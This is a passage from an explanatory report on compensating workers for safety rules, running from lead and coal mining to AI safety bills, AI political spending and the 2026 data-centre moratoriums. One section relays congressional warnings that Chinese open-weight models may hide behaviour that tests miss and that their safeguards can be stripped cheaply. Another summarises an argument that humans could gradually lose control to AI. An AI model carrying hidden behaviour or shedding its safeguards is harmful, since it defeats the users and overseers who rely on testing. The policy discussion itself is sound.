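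The court rejected all three arguments in August 1980, with one judge dissenting. The coal law was a detailed code for one industry, while the OSH Act left the details to OSHA. The abandoned clause would apparently have let workers decide for themselves when to leave, whereas the lead standard removes them according to medical criteria, even against their will. Any rule that prevents illness also reduces workers' compensation claims, and the state schemes remained legally intact. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1981.

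Companies then disputed what "earnings" meant. The mining company Amax moved six workers away from lead and left their former overtime and paid lunch periods out when it calculated their earnings. The commission that reviews OSHA's citations (OSHRC) sided with the company, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1987, according to OSHRC's *Amax Lead Company of Missouri*. The commission still refused to order back pay, and the Fifth Circuit overruled it again in 1990, when the standard was 12 years old.

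The court record gives OSHA's reasons for expecting workers to cooperate once their pay was safe, but not how many later did. The guarantee has lasted, and Michigan has lowered the blood lead level that triggers it. Since December 2018, employers there have had to take a worker off lead work when his blood lead reaches 30 micrograms per decilitre and keep him off it until the level falls below 15, according to Michigan State University.

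### Why few coal miners transfer

A coal miner with early black lung has the right to work in a less dusty part of the mine without a cut in his rate of pay. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, reads his chest X-ray and confidentially mails him the result. He can then claim the right by writing to the mine safety agency, MSHA.

Few eligible miners claim the right to transfer. Reynolds, Halldin and colleagues, in *Coal miner participation in a job transfer program*, found that 509 of 3,547 eligible miners, or 14.4 percent, claimed it between 1986 and 2016. The share was about a third in Utah but under a tenth in Virginia and Kentucky. Half of those who claimed it did so within about two months of their diagnosis, though one miner waited almost 30 years. Some of the others may have retired or left mining soon after the X-ray rather than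 choosing to stay in dusty jobs.

The scheme differs from the lead guarantee in ways that could explain part of this.

| | Lead workers | Coal miners |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the move | The employer, after a test or medical examination | The miner, after NIOSH confirms black lung |
| Can the worker refuse? | No | Yes |
| What the employer must maintain | Earnings, including overtime | Regular rate of pay |

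The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 90.103 Compensation* guarantees the rate of pay of a coal miner who moves to a less dusty job, plus later raises for his type of job, but not his number of hours. For example, a miner who earns $35 an hour and works 50 hours a week, ten of them at time and a half, makes $1,925. If the less dusty job offered only 40 hours, he would make $1,400. OSHA had noticed a similar weakness in the 1970s. It found that coal miners often refused to cooperate with medical checks, and thought this might be because the law did not protect their seniority or future raises.

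Nobody has properly tested the other explanations. Reynolds and colleagues list some from two 1980s articles, including fear of reprisals, doubts that moving would help, and confusion about the scheme. Seniority could cause trouble among miners, because a sick man might take a job that a more senior colleague had been waiting for. NIOSH and MSHA were surveying miners about all this in 1986, but they don't seem to have published the results.

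Publicity has helped a little. The US Department of Labor began promoting the transfer right in 2022. According to Tate's *More Miners Opt Into MSHA Program To Reduce Silica Dust Exposure*, 34 miners signed up in one year, up from seven the year before. So some miners probably hadn't known about the right, but 34 is still a tiny number, and MSHA calls the programme "significantly underused."

Many sick miners never get to choose, because nobody has X-rayed them. The law requires mine operators to provide an X-ray when a miner starts work and another about three years later. Hall, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), in *Submission of mandatory respiratory health examinations among US coal miners*, found that only 13.4 percent of miners had both. The true share is lower, because the researchers could count only miners who had been screened at some point. They found only 18 citations of operators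 for breaking this requirement. The X-ray is free, but nobody has to pay the miner for his travel or lost hours.

According to *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016), screening is voluntary after the first few years, and less than a third of miners take part. If sick miners are no more likely than others to be screened, and 14 percent of those who learn they are ill claim a transfer, about five in every 100 miners with black lung use their right to transfer.

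Fear of the employer may explain both low figures. Terry Lilly, a former mine foreman, told Arnold that when the union was strong he had felt able to stop work in unsafe conditions. Later, he said, he had to keep working in thick dust or lose his job. Carl, the trucker who says what his boss wants to hear, is in a similar position. Guaranteeing his wages won't help much if he expects his employer to find another reason to fire him.

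In 2025 the government broke the promise when it laid off the NIOSH staff who certified X-rays, because a miner can't claim a transfer without that certification (Northern Kentucky Tribune, *Judge orders NIOSH workers for coal miner health back to work*). Harry Wiley, a West Virginia miner with early black lung, applied for a transfer, got no answer and kept working underground (KFF Health News, *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung*). He sued, and on May 13 a federal judge ordered the government to restore the programme.

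The transfer right has largely failed. According to *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline 2026), a report by advocates of stricter mine safety, NIOSH reported in August 2026 that 32.5 percent of long-serving miners in Central Appalachia had black lung, the highest rate since 1978. The main cause is silica dust from the rock that miners now cut through to reach thin seams of coal. Transfers can't prevent that exposure, but they could have moved many more miners out of the dust before their disease got worse.

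### Spain's deal to close its coal mines

Closing coal mines to limit climate change protects the general public, but miners and their towns bear much of the cost. When a Socialist government took office in Spain in June 2018, the country's coal mines employed fewer than 1,700 people and depended on subsidies. EU rules required uncompetitive mines that received state aid to close by the end of that year.

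The government negotiated for six weeks with the mining companies and the unions CCOO, UGT and USO. On October 24 they agreed to close 28 mines in the provinces of Asturias, León and Teruel by the end of 2019. The government promised €250 million for the affected areas between 2019 and 2027.

Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining. A 40-year-old who had earned €100 a day for ten years would receive €45,000. The rest of the money would go to new businesses, public amenities and cleaning up the land. The agreement became law in January 2019, and Spain held a general election that April.

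*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared how much the Socialists' share of the vote had changed since earlier elections in 108 mining municipalities and in 416 others in the same three provinces. If the share rose by 7.8 points in the mining municipalities and six in the others, for example, the estimated effect of the agreement would be the difference, 1.8 points.

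The estimated gain was 1.8 points, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 3.1. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2019, and the gains were larger closer to the mines, which makes a coincidence less likely. An earlier study found that Spanish governing parties lost 1.6 points in places where a company moved jobs abroad, so any gain from closing the main local industry is surprising.

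Most of the Socialists' extra votes probably came from residents who weren't miners, so the results can't show that compensation changed miners' minds. The agreement covered 1,677 workers, about 16 for each mining municipality. The average municipality in the study had some 4,200 residents, and if 2,500 of them voted, 1.8 points would be 45 votes. The Socialists also did no better in mining municipalities with a larger share of miners.

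Those residents didn't necessarily want the mines to close, either. Someone who hated the closures but thought them inevitable could sensibly have voted for the Socialists, because only they had negotiated the agreement and re-electing them was the surest way to get the €250 million.

Bolet and colleagues think the unions were decisive because they explained the deal at local meetings and endorsed it. The Socialists gained about 1.7 points more in the mining areas of Asturias, where miners were more unionised, than in those of León and Teruel. But this compares one province with two others, and Asturias differs from them in many other ways. The interviews are more convincing. A union negotiator and a business negotiator both said the government wanted to close the mines sooner than they would have liked, but that they respected the minister's honesty about it.

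### Will the money arrive, and who will get it?

A promise of money until 2027 requires people to trust governments they haven't elected yet. Surveys cited by Bolet and colleagues find that people are less willing to accept costs now for benefits later when they doubt the benefits will come, and one reason for doubt is that politicians may change course. Wiley's experience would justify that doubt, since his right to a transfer had been law for more than 50 years.

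People in coal regions also care who gets the money. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) surveyed people in coal communities in the United States and India. According to a summary by Bolet and colleagues, respondents preferred spending on the whole community to payments for displaced workers alone. This preference makes sense for someone like the owner of a bar near a mine, who loses customers when the mine closes but gets no redundancy pay. Other research suggests that people see public projects as less like a bribe than cash. Surveys can exaggerate support for hypothetical policies because nobody is campaigning against them, but the Spanish vote is at least consistent with this survey's results.

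Community spending can also address part of a complaint that redundancy pay does not address. A retired miner may have a good income but live in a village whose young people have left to find work. Coal mining also gave these places an identity, and Spain's miners had a special standing in the country's working class. Their jobs were gone permanently, whereas an American lead worker could expect his old job back when his blood lead fell.

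The United Mine Workers' *Preserving Coal Country* (2021) asks for several protections for American miners in a move away from coal: replacement wages, or a top-up for miners who find worse-paid work, along with health coverage, pension contributions, and tuition for miners and their families. A miner whose pay fell from $35 an hour to $22 would get the $13 difference. But the federal government has since put more than $1 billion into supporting the coal industry, according to Perkins and colleagues. Miners who expect the government to save their jobs have less reason to negotiate compensation for losing them.

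Self-employed workers often get nothing from schemes that run through an employer. If a self-employed painter scrapes off old lead paint, nobody has to test his blood or pay him while he recovers. An owner-driver would be just as hard to protect, because his income varies from month to month and a fund would have to decide how much of any drop was due to the rule.

Companies can also use compensation to delay the rule itself. An employer can say it will accept a limit once everyone has agreed on fair payments, and then keep negotiating for years. The Spanish law made this harder by setting a date for the closures as well as the payments. Employers also have less reason to reduce a hazard if taxpayers cover the lost wages. A lead company that pays those wages itself saves money when fewer of its workers need to be moved.

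### Which schemes win people over

Compensation is most likely to work when workers don't have to ask for it. The lead standard requires the employer to act on a test result, while a coal miner has to get screened and then draw attention to his illness. Italian builders depend on their employers to apply to the heat fund, and many employers don't. If few people claim compensation, it is unlikely to make workers more favourable to the rule.

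The payment also has to match what workers lose, including overtime and seniority, and somebody they trust has to vouch for it. Unions did this in Spain, and lead workers could choose their own doctor to do it. These measures would not have satisfied the builders who marched in Melbourne against compulsory vaccination, because most of them weren't asking for money.

Finally, workers compare the offer with what they expect to happen without the rule. Spain's miners were bargaining over an industry that was about to lose its subsidies. Bolet and colleagues expect such agreements to work best where an industry is already weak. They also note that the government could easily afford to compensate so few people. A union in a booming industry, whose members expect another 20 years of high wages, would have little reason to accept €10,000 and 35 days' pay for each year worked.

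## Which AI safety rules would cost whose income

Spain's government could count the coal miners it had to compensate. People whose livelihoods depend on AI are harder to count, because they range from electricians who wire data centres to freelancers who pay a monthly fee for a model. The same rule can also affect them very differently, since a pause in building could halve an electrician's work but barely affect a freelancer.

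### Five kinds of AI-dependent livelihood

Construction workers are the easiest group to identify. Marc Levy (2026) reports in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that union officials estimate data centres account for at least 40 percent of members' working hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half in one electricians' local in the Washington area. These figures may not be typical, because a contractors' association told him that probably only about a third of data centre construction is unionised. The power plants that supply the data centres also provide work.

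Staff and shareholders of AI companies depend on AI most directly. According to California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The venture capital lobby, NVCA (2024), counted more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised $159 billion since 2020. These figures are two years old.

Many start-ups build their products on someone else's model, and freelancers use such models to write code for clients. This group is hard to measure because companies can download many models for free. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer for the Chinese models they run (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

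Employees may also rely on AI for their output. One of Airbnb's models summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. An agent who works faster with these summaries but earns a fixed wage loses no pay if the summaries stop, just as the hourly roofer loses none when he wears a harness. The agent's income depends on AI only if his employer pays him by the case, or would cut wages or jobs without it. Counting everyone who uses AI at work would therefore overstate the number of employees whose income depends on it.

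Finally, some places depend partly on taxes from AI. Taxes from a nearby data centre may fund the job of a teacher who never uses AI. How much a data centre pays depends on the local deal, and Virginia attracted many data centres partly by exempting them from sales tax. California also taxes investors' gains from AI, and NVCA warned legislators that losing even a few AI start-ups could hurt the state's revenue.

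### Six rules and their costs

The table shows how six kinds of AI safety rule would probably affect each group's income in the first year or two. The entries are rough judgements.

| Rule | Data centre builders | AI firms' staff and shareholders | Firms and freelancers using models | Employees using AI | Towns living on the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in building | Lose a lot | Mixed: growth slows, but existing computers gain value | Lose if computing gets dearer | Barely touched | Lose expected tax |
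| Testing before release | Barely touched | Lose a little | Barely touched | Barely touched | Barely touched |
| Liability for harm | Barely touched | Lose | Lose if suppliers withdraw free models | Barely touched | Barely touched |
| Limits on use | Barely touched | Lose a little | Lose a lot if they sell the forbidden use | Gain if it stops intrusive monitoring | Barely touched |
| Required human operator | Barely touched | Lose some sales | Lose savings on labour | Gain if they are the operators | Barely touched |
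| Ban on certain models | Barely touched | Makers lose, rivals gain | Lose a lot without a good substitute | Lose if paid by output | Barely touched |

Suppose an electrician earns $100,000 a year, half of it from work on data centres. A one-year pause on data centre construction would cost him up to $50,000. He would lose less if he found other work, or if the pause exempted projects already under way, as New York's does by covering only new large data centres.

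A freelance web designer earns $5,000 a month and pays $200 of it for an AI model. If a testing rule adds 2 percent to the model's price, she pays $4 more a month, or $48 a year. If the government bans the model and she completes 30 percent less work without it, she loses $18,000 a year in income. If a life is valued at $13 million, the testing rule is worth $48 a year to her if it lowers her yearly risk of death by about 4 in a million. To be worth the lost income, the ban would have to lower that risk by about 1.4 in 1,000, which is ten times the risk of dying on the job that American transport workers faced in 2019.

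Most testing rules require only an examination and a report, and they create work for outside auditors. Testing can cost much more if a regulator may refuse approval, as under the proposed MONITOR Act. A start-up that has promised customers a product based on the next model would have nothing to deliver until the regulator approved that model, and AI company staff who hold shares would also lose money from a long delay.

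The human-operator requirement is the only rule in the table designed to protect jobs. If self-driving trucks had to carry a driver, for example, truckers would keep work that the technology might otherwise eliminate, but their employers would lose much of the savings that made the trucks attractive.

### Start-up founders against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether these models could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, and to be able to shut down those still in their possession.

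Hardly any start-ups train such models, yet more than 130 founders signed a letter from Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, opposing the bill (The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024)). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies, including some in healthcare and finance. That is about 3 percent of the start-ups in NVCA's count, so the letter doesn't show what most founders thought.

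The letter wrongly claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that the criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. Only the attorney general could sue over a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped the required precautions.

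The founders' fear of losing free models was more reasonable. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, and people had done so more than 300 million times. Meta argued that developers would offer fewer models for download if they might be held responsible for what others did with them. A start-up would then have to pay for another model, so a rule that bound only Meta could still cost the start-up money. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also objected that start-ups build their products on the models the bill regulated. The bill could also apply directly to a company that spent at least $10 million modifying a large model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, though few start-ups could afford that.

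Wiener had already amended the bill so that developers did not have to shut down models that had left their possession. He also pointed out that people harmed by a model could sue its developer under existing law, whatever the model cost. So the bill would probably have changed Meta's incentives less than the founders feared, but they could not know how Meta would respond.

Investors organised much of the opposition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, according to Fortune (2024). Founders need investors' money, so a founder who liked the bill might have kept quiet, like Carl, the trucker who says what his boss wants to hear. But investors profit only if some of their start-ups succeed, so founders and investors may well have sincerely agreed.

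AI company staff were divided, and some had a financial reason to stay silent. OpenAI had reportedly made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing stock options worth up to millions of dollars, a term it later dropped. This was similar to the position of the West Virginia miners, who would have had to repay their extra wages if they quit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and publicly raised a safety complaint, supported SB 1047, partly because it protected whistleblowers.

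San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He mentioned California's leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. It's unclear from his veto message how much the industry's money influenced him.

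### Why SB 53 passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53 (Morrison Foerster (2025)). It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects some whistleblowers.

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 most in the burden it put on large developers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that SB 53 shifted the focus from liability to transparency. A developer that must publish a safety plan has much less reason to withdraw a free model than one that might have to pay for a catastrophe. Both bills exempted start-ups and planned a public computing cluster that start-ups could use, so those provisions don't explain why SB 53 succeeded.

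Legislators kept weakening SB 53 to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company above the threshold.

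By September 2025, labour groups and Anthropic, a large AI developer, supported the bill. Two industry groups still opposed it outright, and three more wanted amendments. Australia's 2024 trucking law also addressed opponents' complaints but kept the power to set minimum standards, whereas California got its bill passed by requiring much less.

### Political funds in 2026

In the 2026 US congressional elections, opposition to AI rules was far better funded. Super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit but can't give money to candidates, spent $79 million of AI industry money on 68 House and Senate races. The figure comes from a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

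The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none went to elections. Like the large trucking companies that backed electronic logs, an AI company that already tests its models can have both honest and commercial reasons to want a testing rule.

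The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, two pro-industry funds spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Democrats were also taking governorships from Republicans that night, so Graham's loss may have had little to do with AI.

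In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The funds are weak evidence about ordinary people who depend on AI, because $75 million came from just three donors, each an individual or a couple. Construction unions, which sided with technology companies in disputes over data centres, represent far more people.

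### American companies and Chinese models

Banning a model gets harder once companies have built on it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American businesses increasingly use Chinese models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American models.

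The chairs warn that the weights may carry hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. They compare the models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

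According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The company told investigators that it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Price may therefore be a bigger obstacle for DoorDash than technical difficulty. The investigators also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and concluded that no American model matched the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

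A ban would also be easy to break quietly, because a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

In 12 recommendations, the chairs propose keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but not banning them generally. They also propose helping buyers trace which models a product contains and developing American models that companies can download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An affordable American model would work like pay protection, because it would let companies obey a stricter rule later without losing much.

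Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, had predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed it, and two years later the House chairs still found no competitive American alternative. The veto didn't prevent the dependence Stoica feared, though the bill might have made it worse.

### Do rules get harder to pass as AI spreads?

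In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. Quebec's asbestos towns fit this description well. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can still correct, and keeping alternatives available.

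The freelance designer would lose more from a ban with every client she takes on. In her first month with the model, she might lose only a subscription and the few hours she spent learning to use it. After three years, she may have forgotten how to work without it and priced her jobs on the assumption that she works fast. She would then oppose a ban more strongly, even if the model were no safer.

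*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. In its account, governments and companies have treated people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually does this work, they have less reason to care what people want. Competition pushes each company or country to replace more people, and those who profit can use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

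NVCA's warning about California's tax revenue illustrates one step in this argument, since a government that depends on taxes from AI has its own reason not to slow AI down. The later steps are speculative. Voters still decide who holds office, at least for now, which is why Graham's opponent could use AI money against her.

People who depend on a technology also want it to work. A designer who relies on one AI model has more to lose if it leaks a client's data or fails the night before a deadline, so she has reason to support testing and incident reports. Many Quebec miners wanted both cleaner mills and continued asbestos sales. People who depend on AI may similarly support rules that make it more reliable while opposing rules that take it away.

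But customers mostly demand protection from failures they notice. A model can answer all their questions correctly and still give someone else expert help with a biological weapon. Demand for reliability therefore supports some safety rules much more than others, and may do least for those meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

### Where the workplace comparison fails

A roofer who pays for a harness gets the protection himself, but AI safety rules often impose costs on some people while mostly protecting others. Suppose a one-year pause in building lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by 1 in 1,000. If a life is valued at $13 million, that reduction is worth $13,000 to an electrician who would lose $50,000 from the pause, so he would oppose the pause on financial grounds. The reduction is also worth $13,000 to each of about 340 million other Americans, or $4.4 trillion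 in total. They could easily afford to compensate him, but no existing scheme requires them to.

Nobody can check the figure of 1 in 1,000 either. Roofers know people who have fallen, and inspectors can count deaths before and after a harness rule. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so years without one wouldn't show whether an AI safety rule had worked or was unnecessary. Workers will probably find this risk even harder to judge than the risk of slow diseases such as cancer from asbestos.

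Unlike a dangerous roof, AI can also replace the workers who depend on it. The 2026 evidence on whether this is happening to young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment there shows no clear fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI was not the only cause.

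Politicians have said little about compensating people who lose work to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to classify about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Where speakers proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent of the proposals were for investment and wider adoption, 21.8 percent for regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent for training, and only 2.3 percent for compensation. The compensation proposals were for people harmed by AI, but a fund for people harmed by AI rules would probably start with few advocates too.

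Because AI threatens jobs, a safety rule can save a worker more money than it costs her. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the next model will be good enough for the designer's clients to stop hiring her. If testing delays its release by six months, the delay saves her an average of $7,500 in income, and she can still use her current model. She would then have good financial reasons to oppose a ban on her current model and to support delaying the next one.

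## The 2026 fight over data centres

In 2026, politicians proposed halting the construction of new data centres, first nationally and then state by state. Real electricians had to decide what they thought of a pause like the one that could cost the hypothetical electrician $50,000, and American unions split over the proposals. This was the first large test of whether people who earn their living from AI view AI rules differently from people who don't.

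### A halt until Congress acts

On March 25, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, two leading politicians on the American left, announced a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress regulates AI. In an announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, they called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI."

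The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build large AI data centres, or upgrading them, until new laws met certain conditions. The laws would have to make the federal government review and approve AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Later data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

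The halt would stop projects already under way and last until Congress had met every condition and expressly lifted it. If that took four years and our electrician found no other work, he would lose $200,000. The bill would also forbid exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, making it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

The AI data center moratorium bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only on June 24, with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

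### New York's one-year pause

States moved faster. In May, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium." On June 4 the legislature still passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more. Hochul didn't sign it, and on July 14 she issued her own order, which applies to data centres starting at 50 megawatts.

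*New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, explains how the order works. The state's environmental department sets aside every application for a discretionary permit that it had not already judged complete, but local governments can still issue their own permits. The pause lasts up to a year while the state studies what data centres do to the environment. New York had 30 applications pending, and by October Hochul had made the pause a centrepiece of her reelection campaign (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*).

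WAMC (2026) reported that critics called the order job-killing. But New York had hardly any data centres, according to Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (2026), so builders there lost work they had hoped for more than work they already had.

Texas paused new data centres even though many people there depend on the industry. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted data centres enthusiastically, but in early August he halted approvals for new ones, and a few weeks later he said the companies had "dug their own grave" (Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The same month Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment the year before, signed an order tightening his state's rules.

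According to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026), the New York legislature's stricter bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December. Her order allows a 30-megawatt data centre to go ahead, but the bill would make it wait a year.

### Objections to the building and objections to AI

Many opponents of data centres object to the electricity and water the centres use, their constant hum, and the pollution from their backup generators (Hsu, 2026), but not to AI. PBS reports that in rural areas, conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists have campaigned together over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland. Others fear that AI itself might take their jobs, be used to monitor them at work, or endanger everybody.

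The two groups would disagree about a data centre that generated its own power, recycled its water and made no noise. A neighbour worried about her electricity bill would no longer have a reason to oppose it, while a nurse who thinks hospital software is putting patients in danger would object as much as before.

New York's data centre pause is meant almost entirely to protect people who live near the sites. Hochul said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise (King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Before the pause ends, the state must study energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. It does not have to examine any AI model, so a company could meet every condition and still use its data centre to train a dangerous one.

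The federal bill combines both kinds of objection. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. They also quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would support slowing down if others did too. The bill also discusses utility costs. People who support or oppose it may be thinking only of AI risk or only of utility costs.

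A poll in Ohio suggests that the local objections matter more to the public. In the poll, 67 percent of respondents viewed data centres unfavourably and 18 percent favourably, but opinion reversed when the poll added pledges of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. However, the poll came from a group that promotes data centres, and poll respondents can believe such pledges more easily than people who will live beside a data centre.

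### What the building trades could lose

In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) sent a memo urging its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data centre construction and to ask for strong labour standards instead. The union wrote that bans would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers" (Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026)).

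Building workers go from one temporary job to the next, so a halt affects them quickly. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that when there is no construction, a union member lives on unemployment benefits until they run out. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, was troubled to hear legislators dismiss data centres because they create only temporary jobs. He replied that his whole industry is "a string of temporary jobs."

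The boom has also revived unions that were shrinking. Boilermakers Local 154 in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants closed. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that by May the local was assembling a class of more than 200, and wanted more apprentices, because data centres need new power plants. The trade website Construction Owners reports record union membership.

One industrial park near Reno, Nevada, provided 850,000 hours of work a month in 2026, about as many as in all of 2022, according to IBEW figures in Reuters' *Nevada unions, politicians caught between AI job creation and destruction* (2026). That is equivalent to roughly 5,000 full-time workers, up from about 400.

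Estimates of this work's national importance differ widely. Bloomberg Law, using Census Bureau data, puts data centres at 2.3 percent of American construction spending. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) puts them at nearly 30 percent of the value of all construction. The lower figure fits Bloomberg Law's estimate of $50 billion in private spending on data centres, which is about 2.3 percent of $2.2 trillion, a plausible total for all American construction. The two percentages can't both be right about the same thing, and the higher one probably refers to a narrower category of buildings.

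If the lower figure is right, most builders could get through a moratorium without much trouble, but the electricians in Columbus and Washington who do 40 or 50 percent of their hours on data centres could not. That helps explain why electricians and pipefitters have been so active, since small groups with a lot to lose usually organise better than large groups with less at stake.

Some of the people doing the work have doubts. Christopher Williams, who is 20, left a job as a line cook at $18.50 an hour for data centre work near Reno at more than $22. He told Reuters that he might not fully agree with building data centres everywhere, but that "if I don't take the job, somebody else will." He is in the same position as Schelling's hockey players. If he refused the job, he would lose the wages without stopping any construction, so his decision to take it is weak evidence of how he would vote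 on a moratorium.

Electricians have had a similar argument on Reddit, according to *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*. Some wondered whether they were helping to cause mass unemployment or harming local communities. Others answered that it was work like any other.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

On September 28, five construction unions and four companies launched the American Infrastructure Alliance, which calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labour and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). Nichols reports its members and where it plans to campaign.

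| | American Infrastructure Alliance |
|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI; the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank; QTS, a data centre operator that Blackstone owns |
| Unions | Electrical workers; plumbers and pipefitters; ironworkers; sheet metal and transport workers; insulators |
| First target states | Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana, South Carolina |
| Aim | Agree standards for data centres with state and local officials in 2027, and so avoid moratoriums |

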